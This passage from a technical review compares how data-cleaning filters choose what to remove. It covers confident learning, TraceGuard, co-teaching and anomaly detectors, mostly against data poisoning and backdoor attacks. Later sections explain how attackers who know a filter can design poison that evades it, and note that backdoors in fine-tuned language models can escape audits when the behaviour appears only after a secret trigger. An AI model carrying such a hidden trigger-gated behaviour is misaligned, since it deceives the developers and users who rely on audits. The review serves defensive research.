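Han and colleagues describe the score as an estimated probability of being poisoned, but it depends on the proportion of poisoned images in the verified set, which acts as an assumed contamination rate. An image equally similar to all 22 verified images scores 2/22, or 9%, although the true contamination rate in their experiments was 1%. If τ is 13, the value listed for the network design they chose, an image must be about 0.18 more similar to the poisoned images than to the clean ones to score 0.5. With 200 verified clean images instead of 20, the difference would have to be about 0.35. Verifying more clean images would therefore make the filter remove fewer images, unless the user changed the cut-off.

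The tests used attacks that alter images slightly but leave their labels correct, with the aim of getting one particular image misclassified. In nine settings with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, SAGE caught at least 480 on average and removed 770 to 1,000 images in total. Its false-removal rate was at most about 1%. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most one of the 20 trials per setting (5%) with SAGE. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE caught only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

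SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks. The attack success rate fell from 91% to 13% for one of them, but only from 94% to 46% for another. When the researchers picked the clean examples at random instead of balancing the classes, the filter removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 in the balanced version of the same experiment.

SAGE assumes that the verified poisoned images resemble the other poisoned images. If a dataset contains two unrelated attacks and the defender has examples of only one, there is little reason to expect SAGE to catch the other. An attacker could also make the poisoned images more varied, though this might weaken the attack. Han and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it, nor did they test what happens if a poisoned image ends up among the 20 "clean" ones.

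Finding two poisoned images may be the most laborious part. At a contamination rate of 1%, someone checking random images would need to look at about 200, or about 1,400 if they missed 86% of the poisoned images, as the annotators did for this kind of attack. Han and colleagues assume a slower and more careful forensic inspection.

Checking random examples also estimates the contamination rate directly. If the checks are accurate and two of 200 examples are bad, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If none of 300 are bad, the rate is probably below 1%. Scores alone can't provide such an upper limit. Checking only the most suspicious examples, as Bashari and colleagues do to clean a trusted set, would not give a valid estimate, because those examples aren't a random sample.

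## Cut-offs from agreement between several signals

When the scores of clean and bad examples overlap, a single ranking has no obvious cut-off, but a second signal can help. Suppose two unrelated signals each flag the top 10% of 100,000 examples. About 1,000 examples would appear on both lists by chance. If 3,000 do, chance doesn't explain about 2,000 of them. The overlap between the lists suggests which examples are bad and roughly how many there are. But signals are rarely unrelated among clean examples. For instance, an unusual but legitimate photograph with an unusual caption can look odd on several measures.

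### Confident learning

For mislabelled data, the two signals can be the given label and the prediction of a model that did not train on that example. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, count the cases where the model confidently disagrees with the label, and use the count to decide how many examples to remove:

1. Split the data into parts (they use four). For each part, train a model on the others and use it to predict class probabilities.
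2. For each class, take the examples with that label and average the probability that the model gives the class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each example to the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches several, choose the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Enter the counts in a table, with a row for each given label and a column for each assigned class.
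5. Scale up each row to the number of examples with that label. The entries where label and class differ then estimate the number of label errors.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images labelled "cat" and 500 labelled "dog", with thresholds of 0.80 and 0.70. The threshold for dogs is lower because the model is less sure about them. An image labelled "cat" with a 75% probability of being a dog counts as a mislabelled dog. At 65% it would count as neither, although "dog" is the likelier class. The table might look like this:

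| Given label | Assigned to cat | Assigned to dog | Not counted | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (1,000) | 720 | 80 | 200 | 80/800 × 1,000 = 100 |
| Dog (500) | 20 | 380 | 100 | 20/400 × 500 = 25 |

The estimated contamination rate is 125/1,500, or 8.3%. The user can remove only the 100 images that the model confidently assigned to the other class. Alternatively, the user can remove 125 images, taking the 100 "cat" images with the lowest cat probability and the 25 "dog" images with the lowest dog probability. The second option assumes that errors are as common among the uncounted images as among the counted ones, which is a guess, since the uncounted images are the ones the model did not classify confidently.

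Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the mislabelled examples under three conditions. The chance of a wrong label must depend only on the true class. Examples of a class must be more likely to carry its label than examples of any other class. The model's probabilities may be wrong, but not by enough to put any example on the wrong side of a threshold. This last condition is demanding because it requires the model to already separate right labels from wrong ones.

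In practice, the fraction of examples the method removed rose with the contamination rate but exceeded it. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong, Northcutt and colleagues caught 86% to 88% of the errors by removing the confident disagreements, and 67% to 70% of the removed examples were mislabelled. These figures imply that they removed about 25% of the examples. With 40% of labels wrong, the fraction removed was about 45%.

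The version that removes the estimated number of errors in each class overshot by more at the lower rate, where its results imply an estimate of 29% to 30% against a true rate of 20%. Northcutt and colleagues report a typical error of 0.004 per table entry, as a share of the dataset. But a ten-class table has 100 entries, so errors of that size can add up to an overestimate of 10 percentage points.

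Removing too much did little harm in these tests. At 20% noise, removing the confident disagreements raised the trained model's accuracy from about 79% to 91%, and at 40% noise from about 60% to 87%. On ImageNet, which had no planted errors, people checked 500 of the flagged images and found problems with 58%. Some had the wrong label, while others showed several objects or belonged to overlapping classes such as "missile" and "projectile".

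### Later tests of the estimated error count

Later tests showed that confident learning's count of wrong labels can also be too low. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, compared its estimates with the true rate on several versions of CIFAR-10, and most were between 70% and 101% of that rate. On CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, confident learning estimated 34.7% when the true rate was 41.3%.

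They also give a useful identity, which holds for any filter that uses the share of flagged examples as its estimate:

estimated rate = true rate × recall / precision,

where precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad. If recall and precision are both 70%, the estimate is exactly right, even though three in ten of the removed examples are clean. An accurate count is therefore weak evidence that the filter chose the right examples.

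Confident learning did much worse on RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents released through litigation against tobacco companies. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested it on documents where 11.8% of the labels were wrong. It underestimated this error rate by a factor of two to six. It found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, and 39.7% to 57.1% of the labels it flagged were actually wrong.

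Systematic labelling mistakes, which a model can learn as if they were correct, probably explain part of this. Larson and Leach found that 31.3% of the documents labelled as letters had the wrong label, compared with 1.5% of the résumés. Duplicates may also contribute, since 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. If two copies share a wrong label, a model trained on one will tend to repeat the mistake on the other, so splitting the data no longer provides an independent check on the label.

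Li, Fan and colleagues propose a different comparison, which also works on a model that has already memorised its wrong labels. They record which of the model's parameters an example's gradient would change, ignoring the size of the change. They then relabel the example with the class whose usual pattern is most similar, and flag it if the new label fits better than the old one. The rule needs no threshold because it compares two numbers for the same example.

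On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this approach flagged 31% to 72% of the wrong labels, and 94% to 98% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Because it missed many wrong labels and flagged few correct ones, its estimate of the contamination rate is best read as a lower bound.

### TraceGuard's six features

Confident learning needs labels from a fixed list of classes, which captions and written answers don't have. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for poisoned image-text pairs. It needs neither an assumed contamination rate nor a trusted set, and it runs before the model is trained.

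Li, Xiao and colleagues start from the idea that a small group of poisoned examples can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction. An attacker can make every pair look plausible, but the pairs still need to share a pattern, such as a trigger or a repeated association between two concepts. They show mathematically that a successful attack needs such a pattern, under an approximation of how training works. They don't prove that a filter can detect the pattern, which they treat as a question for experiments.

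TraceGuard uses public encoders to turn each image and each text into a list of numbers. It finds every example's ten nearest neighbours by image and its ten nearest by text, and calculates six features:

- **Image-to-text support** is the similarity between the example's text and the texts of its image neighbours. A low value is suspicious.
- **Text-to-image support** is the similarity between its image and the images of its text neighbours. A low value is suspicious here too.
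- **Neighbour disagreement** measures whether moving to image neighbours and then to their text neighbours leads to different examples than moving in the opposite order.
- **Support gap** measures how much less similar the neighbours are in the other medium than in the one used to find them.
- **Phrase frequency** is the share of the dataset that contains the example's most common short phrase.
- **Erasure gain** measures how much closer the text gets to the texts of its image neighbours when one phrase is deleted.

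No single feature works against every attack. With a cut-off that removed 5% of clean examples, neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the poisoned examples in one attack and 9% in another. Against a third attack, even the best feature caught only 28%.

### Choosing the removal fraction from agreement

TraceGuard builds five rankings from the six features. The first uses both kinds of support, and the second uses neighbour disagreement alone. The third uses the higher of each example's positions on erasure gain and phrase frequency, and the fourth does the same for erasure gain and the support gap. The fifth uses each example's highest position on any of the six features.

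The filter then counts how many of the five rankings place example i in their top 10%. This count, aᵢ, runs from 0 to 5 and averages 0.5 over the dataset. The rankings share features, so a count of 4 is not four independent pieces of evidence.

The contrast of a set S is

c(S) = average count inside S − average count outside S.

TraceGuard picks the ranking whose top examples most often rank highly in the others too. It considers removing the top 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of that ranking, and so on up to 70%. Among the fractions p with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one that maximises

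p(c(Sₚ) − γ), with γ = 2.

Multiplying by p favours larger sets, and subtracting γ stops the set from growing once the added examples no longer stand out. Here are three candidate fractions with invented counts:

| Fraction p | Average count inside | Average count outside | Contrast | p(c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0 | 0.43 | 3.57 | 0.031 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 0.34 | 3.26 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.29 | 2.11 | 0.011 |

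The top 2% has the highest contrast, but the next 3% of examples also have high counts, so the rule selects 5%. The examples between 5% and 10% have an average count of only 1.2, so including them would dilute the set. If no fraction reaches a contrast of 1, the rule defaults to the smallest, 1%.

The chosen set is provisional, because the ranking may have put some clean examples above the cut and some poisoned ones below it. TraceGuard searches for phrases that are common in the set but rare in the whole dataset. Suppose that in a dataset of 100,000 examples, one such phrase appears in 1,500 of the 5,000 selected examples and in 300 others. Those 1,800 examples form an alternative set. If their average count is 4.2, the contrast is 3.77, which is higher than the chosen set's 3.26, so the filter removes the 1,800 and keeps the other 3,500 selected examples.

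When no single phrase is common enough, several rare phrases together can define the alternative set. If that fails, the filter looks for a sharp drop in the feature values just below a small group of the highest ones. It removes only one set, because merging sets based on different patterns might bring in unrelated clean examples.

### Results on 19 attacks

Li, Xiao and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations with the same settings. On average, it caught 98.4% of poisoned examples and removed 5.4% of clean ones. The filter with the next highest recall caught 46.9% of poisoned examples and removed 23.0% of clean ones. TraceGuard's recall never fell below 90%, and its false-removal rate ranged from 0% to 16.2%. For models trained on the filtered data, the attack success rate (or a similar measure) was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations.

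Two kinds of control, both removing the same number of examples as TraceGuard, help explain these results. In the first, Li, Xiao and colleagues chose the examples at random or by ordinary measures of similarity and density. Against BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on image-text models, both methods left the attack success rate at about 88%, roughly the same as with no filter, while TraceGuard reduced it to 4.2%. The second control averaged the six features into one ranking. It did much worse than TraceGuard on all five attacks where they tried it, with attack success rates from 24% to 100%.

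The other control always removed 5% of the data. Across the same five attacks, it left attack success rates between 59% and 100%, compared with at most 3.2% for TraceGuard. This gap is weaker evidence for an adaptive removal fraction than its size suggests. In two of the five cases, TraceGuard also removed 5%, so the difference there came entirely from which examples it chose.

### Results as the contamination rate varies

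Experiments with different contamination rates test the removal fraction better, although each used only one training run. When the BadCLIP++ attack contaminated 20% of the data, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the data, including every poisoned example. This reduced the attack success rate from 99.2% to 4.0%, while removing a fixed 5% left it at 97.6%.

At all four nonzero contamination rates tested below 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data but caught none of the BadCLIP++ examples. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where it caught all of them at a rate of only about 0.3%, judging by the reported removals. The datasets in this test were fresh samples of clean and poisoned examples, so the makeup of a dataset may matter as much as its contamination rate.

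With 10% contamination, TraceGuard caught every example of a backdoor triggered by an ordinary visual concept. With 20%, it caught only 3.4%, and the attack succeeded 90% of the time. An oracle cut-off on the same ranking reduced the success rate to 0.01%, so the failure in this case came from the choice of what to remove rather than from the ranking.

When TokenSwap, an attack on image captioning, poisoned half the data, TraceGuard and the oracle cut-off both removed half of the examples. TraceGuard caught 92% of the poisoned ones, but the oracle cut-off caught only 51%, about what random removal would achieve. Knowing the exact contamination rate didn't help because the ranking barely separated poisoned examples from clean ones. TraceGuard did better because of its refinement step. At 25% contamination, TraceGuard again removed half the data, including all the poisoned examples and a third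 of the clean ones.

### False alarms and missed poison

TraceGuard doesn't reliably detect when a dataset is clean. It removed between 5% and 10% of the examples from three poison-free datasets, and 20% from a mixture of four sources. Within the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. Combining sources can create the same odd relationships between images and texts that the filter treats as signs of poison. The fallback to 1% also means that the filter selects some examples even when it finds no clear contrast.

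High recall doesn't guarantee safety either. Against ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons captions, TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poisoned examples, yet the attack success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a follow-up experiment, removing only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had detected left the rate at 79.0%, while removing every poisoned example reduced it to 1.6%. The missed examples were enough for the attack to work, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of remaining poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data.

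Whether the filter works can depend on the encoder. Recall against BadCLIP++ was 100% with one version of the CLIP encoder and 1% with another. When a dataset contained four attacks, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the examples from three but almost none from BadCLIP++. Because TraceGuard removes only one set of examples, it can easily miss a second pattern.

An attacker who knows the method can also vary the pattern. For one attack on image retrieval, two alternative wordings reduced the method's recall from 100% to 13% without clearly weakening the attack. For BadCLIP++, changing only the wording didn't help the attacker. Changing the images as well, with four wordings, reduced recall to 1% but also cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 8%. So hiding the shared pattern sometimes weakens the attack, as the theory suggests, but not always.

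### A score with its cut-off at zero

Pal and colleagues adapt scaled prediction consistency, which checks whether a model's predictions for an image agree at different brightness levels. Each of the 11 levels contributes +1 if the predicted class stays the same and −1 if it changes, and the score is the average. An image whose class stays the same at nine levels scores (9 − 2)/11 = 0.64, and one whose class stays the same at four scores −0.27. The filter removes every image with a score above zero, meaning that its class stayed the same at a majority of the levels.

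The new scale alone changes nothing, because its zero corresponds to 0.5 on the original scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The improvement must come from a mask that hides most of the image. Ideally, the mask leaves only the trigger area visible, so a poisoned image keeps its predicted class while a clean image loses the object the model recognised. Pal and colleagues also darken the image slightly first, so that the trigger survives more of the brightening.

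Nobody knows the trigger in advance, so the method alternates between two steps:

1. With the current mask, flag every image that has a positive score.
2. Adjust the mask so that the predictions for flagged images change as little as possible under brightening, with a penalty for large masks.

The first step flags images to minimise the total score of those left unflagged. Flagging an image removes its score from that total, so the best choice is to flag exactly the images with positive scores, however many there are.

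At 10% contamination, the results included these:

| Dataset | Attack | Recall | False-removal rate | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 100% | 15.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended pattern | 99.9% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Warping (WaNet) | 87.9% | 11.3% | 32.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Patch | 100% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Blended pattern | 97.9% | 0.6% | 32.4% |
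| 200-class ImageNet | Patch | 100% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 200-class ImageNet | Blended pattern | 93.5% | 0.3% | 89.3% |

Without filtering, every attack in the table succeeded at least 98% of the time. The patch results on the two larger datasets are excellent. The last row is another case in which the attack survived filtering despite high recall.

The same cut-off of zero removed far more clean images from CIFAR-10 than from the larger datasets, so the false-removal rate can vary even when the cut-off doesn't. Retraining on the filtered CIFAR-10 data also lowered ordinary accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points. That is a large drop for losing 10% to 16% of the clean images, which suggests that the filter removed especially useful images or too many from certain classes. When an attack poisoned only 0.3% of the images, the filter removed about 136 of the 150 poisoned images and roughly 6,000 clean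 ones.

The method assumes that the trigger still works when the image is brighter and mostly hidden, and that one mask can expose it in every poisoned image. A small patch in a fixed position fits these assumptions well. The DFST attack doesn't seem to fit them, and the score's AUROC against it was 0.58, barely better than chance.

Pal and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by designing a trigger against a mask the filter had already found. The trigger still worked every time, and it lowered the average score of poisoned images from 0.99 to −0.72, so a cut-off at zero would have missed most of them. But the filter trains a new model and finds a new mask for each dataset. When they ran it from the start on data containing this trigger, it achieved an AUROC of 0.95.

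## How filters behave when the assumed rate is wrong or the data are hostile

In many published tests, the researchers planted the bad examples themselves and set the filter to the contamination rate they had used. A user has to guess the rate, and the guess may be several times too high or too low. Even the right rate may not help if an attacker designed the bad examples to get past the filter.

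### Four ways to test a filter

Researchers can vary the true contamination rate while keeping the filter's settings fixed. This is much like what a user does who picks a setting once and applies it to data of unknown quality. But bad examples distort many scores, which makes dirtier data harder to rank, so this design can't show how much of a decline in performance comes from the wrong assumed rate.

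Varying the assumed rate β on the same data isolates its effect and shows whether guessing too high does more harm than guessing too low, but only at that data's contamination rate. Removing 1.5 times as many examples as are bad takes an extra 0.5% of the data when 1% is bad and an extra 25% when half is bad. Testing several assumed rates at each of several true rates shows how the comparison changes with the true rate.

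Comparing the filter with an oracle cut-off on the same ranking shows whether errors come from the cut-off or the ranking. If the oracle does much better, the filter cut in the wrong place. If the oracle also fails, a better estimate of the rate wouldn't have helped. γGMM's 12% loss in F1 score comes from a comparison like this, and TraceGuard's rate sweep included both outcomes. Some studies instead use a model trained on perfectly cleaned data as the reference, which measures the combined effect of both kinds of error.

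The simplest test is to run the filter on clean data, where every removal is a mistake. A good result doesn't show that the filter has high recall, because a filter that removes nothing would get a perfect score.

### Anomaly detectors trained on contaminated data

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags anything that differs. If its training set contains anomalies, it may learn to accept them. Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, clean the training set as follows:

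1. Split the data at random into five parts and train a simple detector on each.
2. Let each detector score the whole training set and flag the share β with the highest scores.
3. Remove every example that at least one detector flagged.
4. Train the network that supplies the representations on what is left, and repeat.

The filter removes more than the share β unless all five detectors flag the same examples.

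In a CIFAR-10 test, Yoon and colleagues treated one class as normal and added images from the others as anomalies. With 10% anomalies, the results changed little for β between 10% and 20%, and got worse as β fell below 10%. The pattern was similar for photographs of manufactured products. They recommend setting β to one to two times the true anomaly rate.

Mistakenly removing normal images did little harm in these experiments. When 6% of the CIFAR-10 images were anomalies and the filter caught 80% of them, only 28% of the images it removed were anomalies, so it also removed about 13% of the normal images. At the same contamination rate, filtering raised the detector's AUROC on test images from 0.855 to 0.910. A more cautious version, which removed an image only if most of the five detectors flagged it, reached 0.893.

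Yoon and colleagues also varied the true rate. Without filtering, the AUROC fell from 0.921 on clean data to 0.836 at 10% contamination. With filtering, it was 0.899, within 2.5 points of an oracle that removes every anomaly. But they set β to twice the true rate, or to 0.5% for clean data, so these results apply to a user who knows the rate. They provide little evidence about false alarms when the user wrongly expects contamination.

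One proposal for an unknown rate is to split the scores with Otsu's method, which minimizes the variance within the two groups, and then set β to twice the share of examples in the suspicious group. In tests, this performed almost as well as a filter given the true rate. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.906, compared with 0.910 when the rate was known. On a medical dataset with 1.5% anomalies, the F1 score was 62%, compared with 64% when the rate was known and 51% without filtering.

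Otsu's method can badly overestimate a small contamination rate, so those scores must have suited it. If clean scores follow a normal distribution and there are no bad examples, it cuts at the mean and flags half of the data. Removing twice that share would discard the whole dataset. In the worked example at 10% contamination, where clean scores centre on 0 and bad scores on 3, it would flag about 30%.

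### Learning from the flagged examples

Assuming the wrong rate can have different effects if the program learns from the flagged examples instead of deleting them. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of handling the share β of each training batch that looks most anomalous. "Refine" deletes these examples. The "hard" version of the paper's method trains the detector to treat them as anomalies, and the "soft" version trains it to treat them as half normal and half anomalous.

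With 10% anomalies in CIFAR-10 and β set to the true contamination rate, the AUROC was 91.3% with no treatment, 93.5% with deletion and 94.9% with either version of the new method. Training on clean data gave 95.7%. Deletion therefore recovered only half of the loss even with the correct rate, and imperfect ranking probably explains most of the rest.

Qiu and colleagues then tested different combinations of true and assumed rates. An error of 5 percentage points in β lowered the hard version's AUROC by at most 1.4 points. The hard version always beat deletion when β was too low. The soft version was especially robust when β was too high, and it beat deletion even when β was wrong by up to 15 points. Both versions always did better than no treatment.

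If β is too high, the hard version trains the detector to treat some normal images as anomalies, which can do more harm than discarding them. The soft version limits that harm by also training on each flagged image as normal.

The same study gives a reason for caution when applying these methods to data that are hard to rank. On surveillance video, deletion lowered the AUROC from 85.2% to 82.7% with 10% anomalies, and from 76.0% to 74.9% with 20%. The hard version scored even lower at 20%, with an AUROC of 59.6%. Only the soft version beat no treatment at every rate tested.

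### Training with wrong labels

Co-teaching (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), an influential method for mislabelled data, takes the contamination rate as an input. It trains two networks side by side. In each small batch, each network selects the examples with the lowest loss for the other to train on. The share dropped from each batch starts at zero and rises to β over the first ten passes through the data. Dropped examples can return in a later pass, so wrongly dropping one does less harm than deleting it permanently.

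Han, Yao and colleagues crossed three kinds of label noise with five assumed rates on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The table gives test accuracy:

| Wrong labels | No filtering | β half the true rate | β three quarters | β correct | β 1.25 times | β 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94.1% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| 50%, random | 66.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% | 91.3% | 98.6% | 79.4% |
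| 45%, always the same wrong class for each digit | 56.5% | 66.7% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 97.9% | 69.5% |

Setting the assumed contamination rate to the true rate never worked best. When the ranking is imperfect, a moderate overestimate removes some of the bad examples that are ranked as less suspicious than clean ones.

A larger overestimate helped at 20% noise but was very harmful in the other two rows. With half of the labels wrong, a β of 1.5 times the true rate drops 75% of each batch, including at least half of the correctly labelled digits. Han, Yao and colleagues suggest that the networks then have too little training data. That may be only part of the explanation, since a quarter of MNIST is 15,000 digits, which is normally plenty for good accuracy. Training on only the easiest examples may also have lowered accuracy.

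A more recent adaptation of co-teaching sets the share from the data. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) reports that a fixed rate worked poorly when the true rate was unknown. Its replacement drops

10% + 0.2 × (share of the batch on which the two networks disagree),

up to a maximum of 50%. The share can't exceed 1, so the formula always gives between 10% and 30%, and the maximum never takes effect. The rule would drop at least 10% of a clean dataset and far too little of one in which half of the labels are wrong.

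At extreme noise levels, removing too much can be a worse mistake than removing too little. Li, Lu and colleagues tested their method XMix as an addition to ProMix, another method that selects examples with trustworthy labels. With 90% label noise on CIFAR-10, ProMix alone kept 44% of the correct labels, and 55% of the labels it kept were wrong. Adding XMix raised these figures to 96% and 66%, yet accuracy rose from 93.4% to 95.9%. XMix also changed how the network learned from unlabelled images, so the gain can't be attributed to selection alone, but the result suggests that when correct labels are scarce, it is worth keeping more of them even if more wrong labels are kept too.

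### Whether to guess high or low

Guessing somewhat too high did less harm than guessing too low in most of these experiments. Anderson and Phillips found something similar in 2025 when estimating averages. The worked example at 10% contamination shows when to expect this. The table gives results for 100,000 examples, with costs in units of one lost clean example:

| Share removed | Bad examples left | Clean examples removed | Cost if a bad example does ten times as much harm | Cost if both mistakes do equal harm |
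|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,110 | 110 | 51,200 | 5,200 |
| 10% | 1,750 | 1,750 | 19,200 | 3,500 |
| 15% | 700 | 5,700 | 12,700 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 360 | 10,360 | 14,000 | 10,700 |

If keeping a bad example is ten times as harmful as removing a good one, assuming half the true contamination rate does nearly four times as much harm as assuming double the rate. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, assuming double the rate does about twice as much harm as assuming half.

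Most of the experiments above resemble the first case, because they used large sets of similar images and the model could easily spare some clean ones. The balance shifts when clean examples are scarce, when the program learns the wrong lesson from flagged ones, or when the filter removes especially useful data, as probably happened in Reddy and colleagues' sweep of fine-tuning data.

The advice to guess high is therefore reasonable for a user who has plenty of data and a rough idea of the contamination rate. It is less useful to someone who can't tell 0.1% from 10%. If the true rate is 0.1% and the user doubles an estimate of 10%, the filter removes 20% of the data to catch outliers that make up at most 0.1% of it.

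### Cut-offs that bad examples can move

Accidental mistakes can mask each other by increasing the spread of the scores. An attacker can also choose bad examples that shift the filter's estimate of what is normal.

Suppose clean examples are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a filter removes anything more than 3 from the average. If the filter knows the true centre, no bad example beyond 3 survives. Now suppose it uses the average of the data it receives, and a share p of these data are bad examples at a single point x. They move the average to px, so their distance from it is only (1 − p)x, and they survive as long as

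x ≤ 3/(1 − p).

When 3% of the data are bad, the filter's upper limit is 3.09, hardly different from 3, but at 23% the average moves to 0.9 and the upper limit to 3.9. The lower limit moves to −2.1, so the filter also removes the clean examples below it, which make up 1.8% of the clean data instead of the usual 0.1%. Knowing the contamination rate exactly would not fix this, because the error is in the average.

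Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much this matters for simple linear classifiers. They combined two filters. One removes examples too far from the average of their class. The other looks only at the line joining the two class averages and removes examples that lie too far along it. They compared a version that knew the true averages with one that calculated them from the contaminated data. An attacker added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean data, or 23% of the total:

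| Task | Test error without poison | Filters with true averages | Filters with averages from the received data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the digits 1 and 7 apart | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Telling dogs and fish apart | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |

An error of 40% is close to random guessing. The poisoned examples had moved the class averages enough to rotate the line between them, so the filter was measuring in the wrong direction. At 5% poison or less, the ordinary filters still kept both datasets safe.

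Basing the filters on the true averages did not help on a third task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had almost 90,000 features, one for each distinct word, and Steinhardt and colleagues explain that the many irrelevant ones leave an attacker plenty of room to add poison that passes the filters. Even a filter that poison can't shift needs a score that separates clean from bad examples.

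### Attackers who know the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five common filters against attackers who knew how each one worked. The filters scored examples by:

- distance from the class average;
- distance from the class average along the line between the two classes;
- training loss;
- the part of the example that the main directions of variation in the data don't explain;
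- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each filter removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The table shows the test error left by the best of the filters tried on each dataset:

| Dataset | Filters tried | Error without poison | Error with poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, spam or not | 5 | 3% | 24% |
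| Film reviews | 5 | 12% | 29% |
| Handwritten digits, ten classes | 2 | 7.5% | 14% |

The filters removed about 1.7 times as many examples as the attacker had added, more than the usual factor of 1.5. The assumed rate was therefore more than high enough, and the filters failed because they ranked the examples poorly. They judge examples one at a time, and a group of poisoned examples can do damage together while each one looks ordinary. Every older attack that Koh and colleagues tried failed against the filters, because none of those attacks took the filters into account. Stopping such attacks is therefore poor evidence that a filter will stop an attack designed to evade it.

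The attackers also had an advantage, because they knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. Without the test data, the most damaging attack on the email dataset produced an error of 19% instead of 24%. When the defender used a loss function or training algorithm the attacker didn't expect, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other four filters didn't. All the models were linear, so the error figures may not apply to neural networks.

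Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poisoned data for fine-tuning language models get past even filters designed with full knowledge of the attack.

### Bounds on the damage

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a better one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculate an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack of a given size. For a model θ, and poison equal to a fraction ε of the clean data, the limit on the average loss is

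average loss on the clean data + ε × highest loss on any example the filter would keep.

The second term covers the worst case, in which every poisoned example is the most harmful one that the filter allows. Any θ gives a valid limit, so the program searches for the θ that makes the limit smallest. With 30% poison and filters that used the true averages, the limits on test error were 7% for the digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. The attacks tested caused at most 4% test error.

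The calculation assumes that performance on the training data carries over to new data and that the filter removes little useful clean data. It also needs the clean data and an upper limit on the amount of poison, which is usually unknown. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, and say that it doesn't guarantee the performance of a deployed model. The method requires a loss function in which every local minimum is a global minimum, which excludes neural networks. Limiting average error also doesn't rule out a backdoor that affects only a few inputs.

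### Limits on the influence of each source

A developer can also limit how much any one source of data can affect the predictions. One way is to assign each source to one of 100 groups, train a separate model on each group and let the models vote. A bad source can then change at most one vote. If a class wins by 60 votes to 40, nine or fewer bad sources can't overturn the result, whatever data they supply.

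This guarantee requires no suspicion score or estimate of the contamination rate, but it holds only up to a certain number of bad sources, so it fails if one attacker can pose as many sources. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents from separate sources, the number that was enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models. Each model would see less than 0.2% of the data on average, and large language models trained on so little would be much weaker.

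Regularisation, which penalises large model parameters, takes less computation to limit the influence of individual examples, but it has no such guarantee. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made the email classifier more vulnerable when the filter used distance from the class average. The constrained model was less able to fit both the poisoned and the clean examples, so it made more mistakes on the clean ones. With the loss filter, stronger regularisation sometimes made the filter more effective.

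### Checks of the trained model

Testing the finished model measures what the developer ultimately cares about, and it can reveal damage from bad examples that no filter caught. Draganov and colleagues audited models in several ways, including automated interviews and direct questions about the model's preferences. The audits sometimes detected an attack, but they did worse when the resulting behaviour appeared only after a secret trigger.

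A clean audit result covers only the inputs that the auditors tried. A model that behaves properly on hundreds of randomly chosen requests could still misbehave whenever a request contains an unknown trigger. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining audits with checks of the dataset and records of where the data came from. These records could help a developer trace a fault to its source, remove that source's data and retrain.
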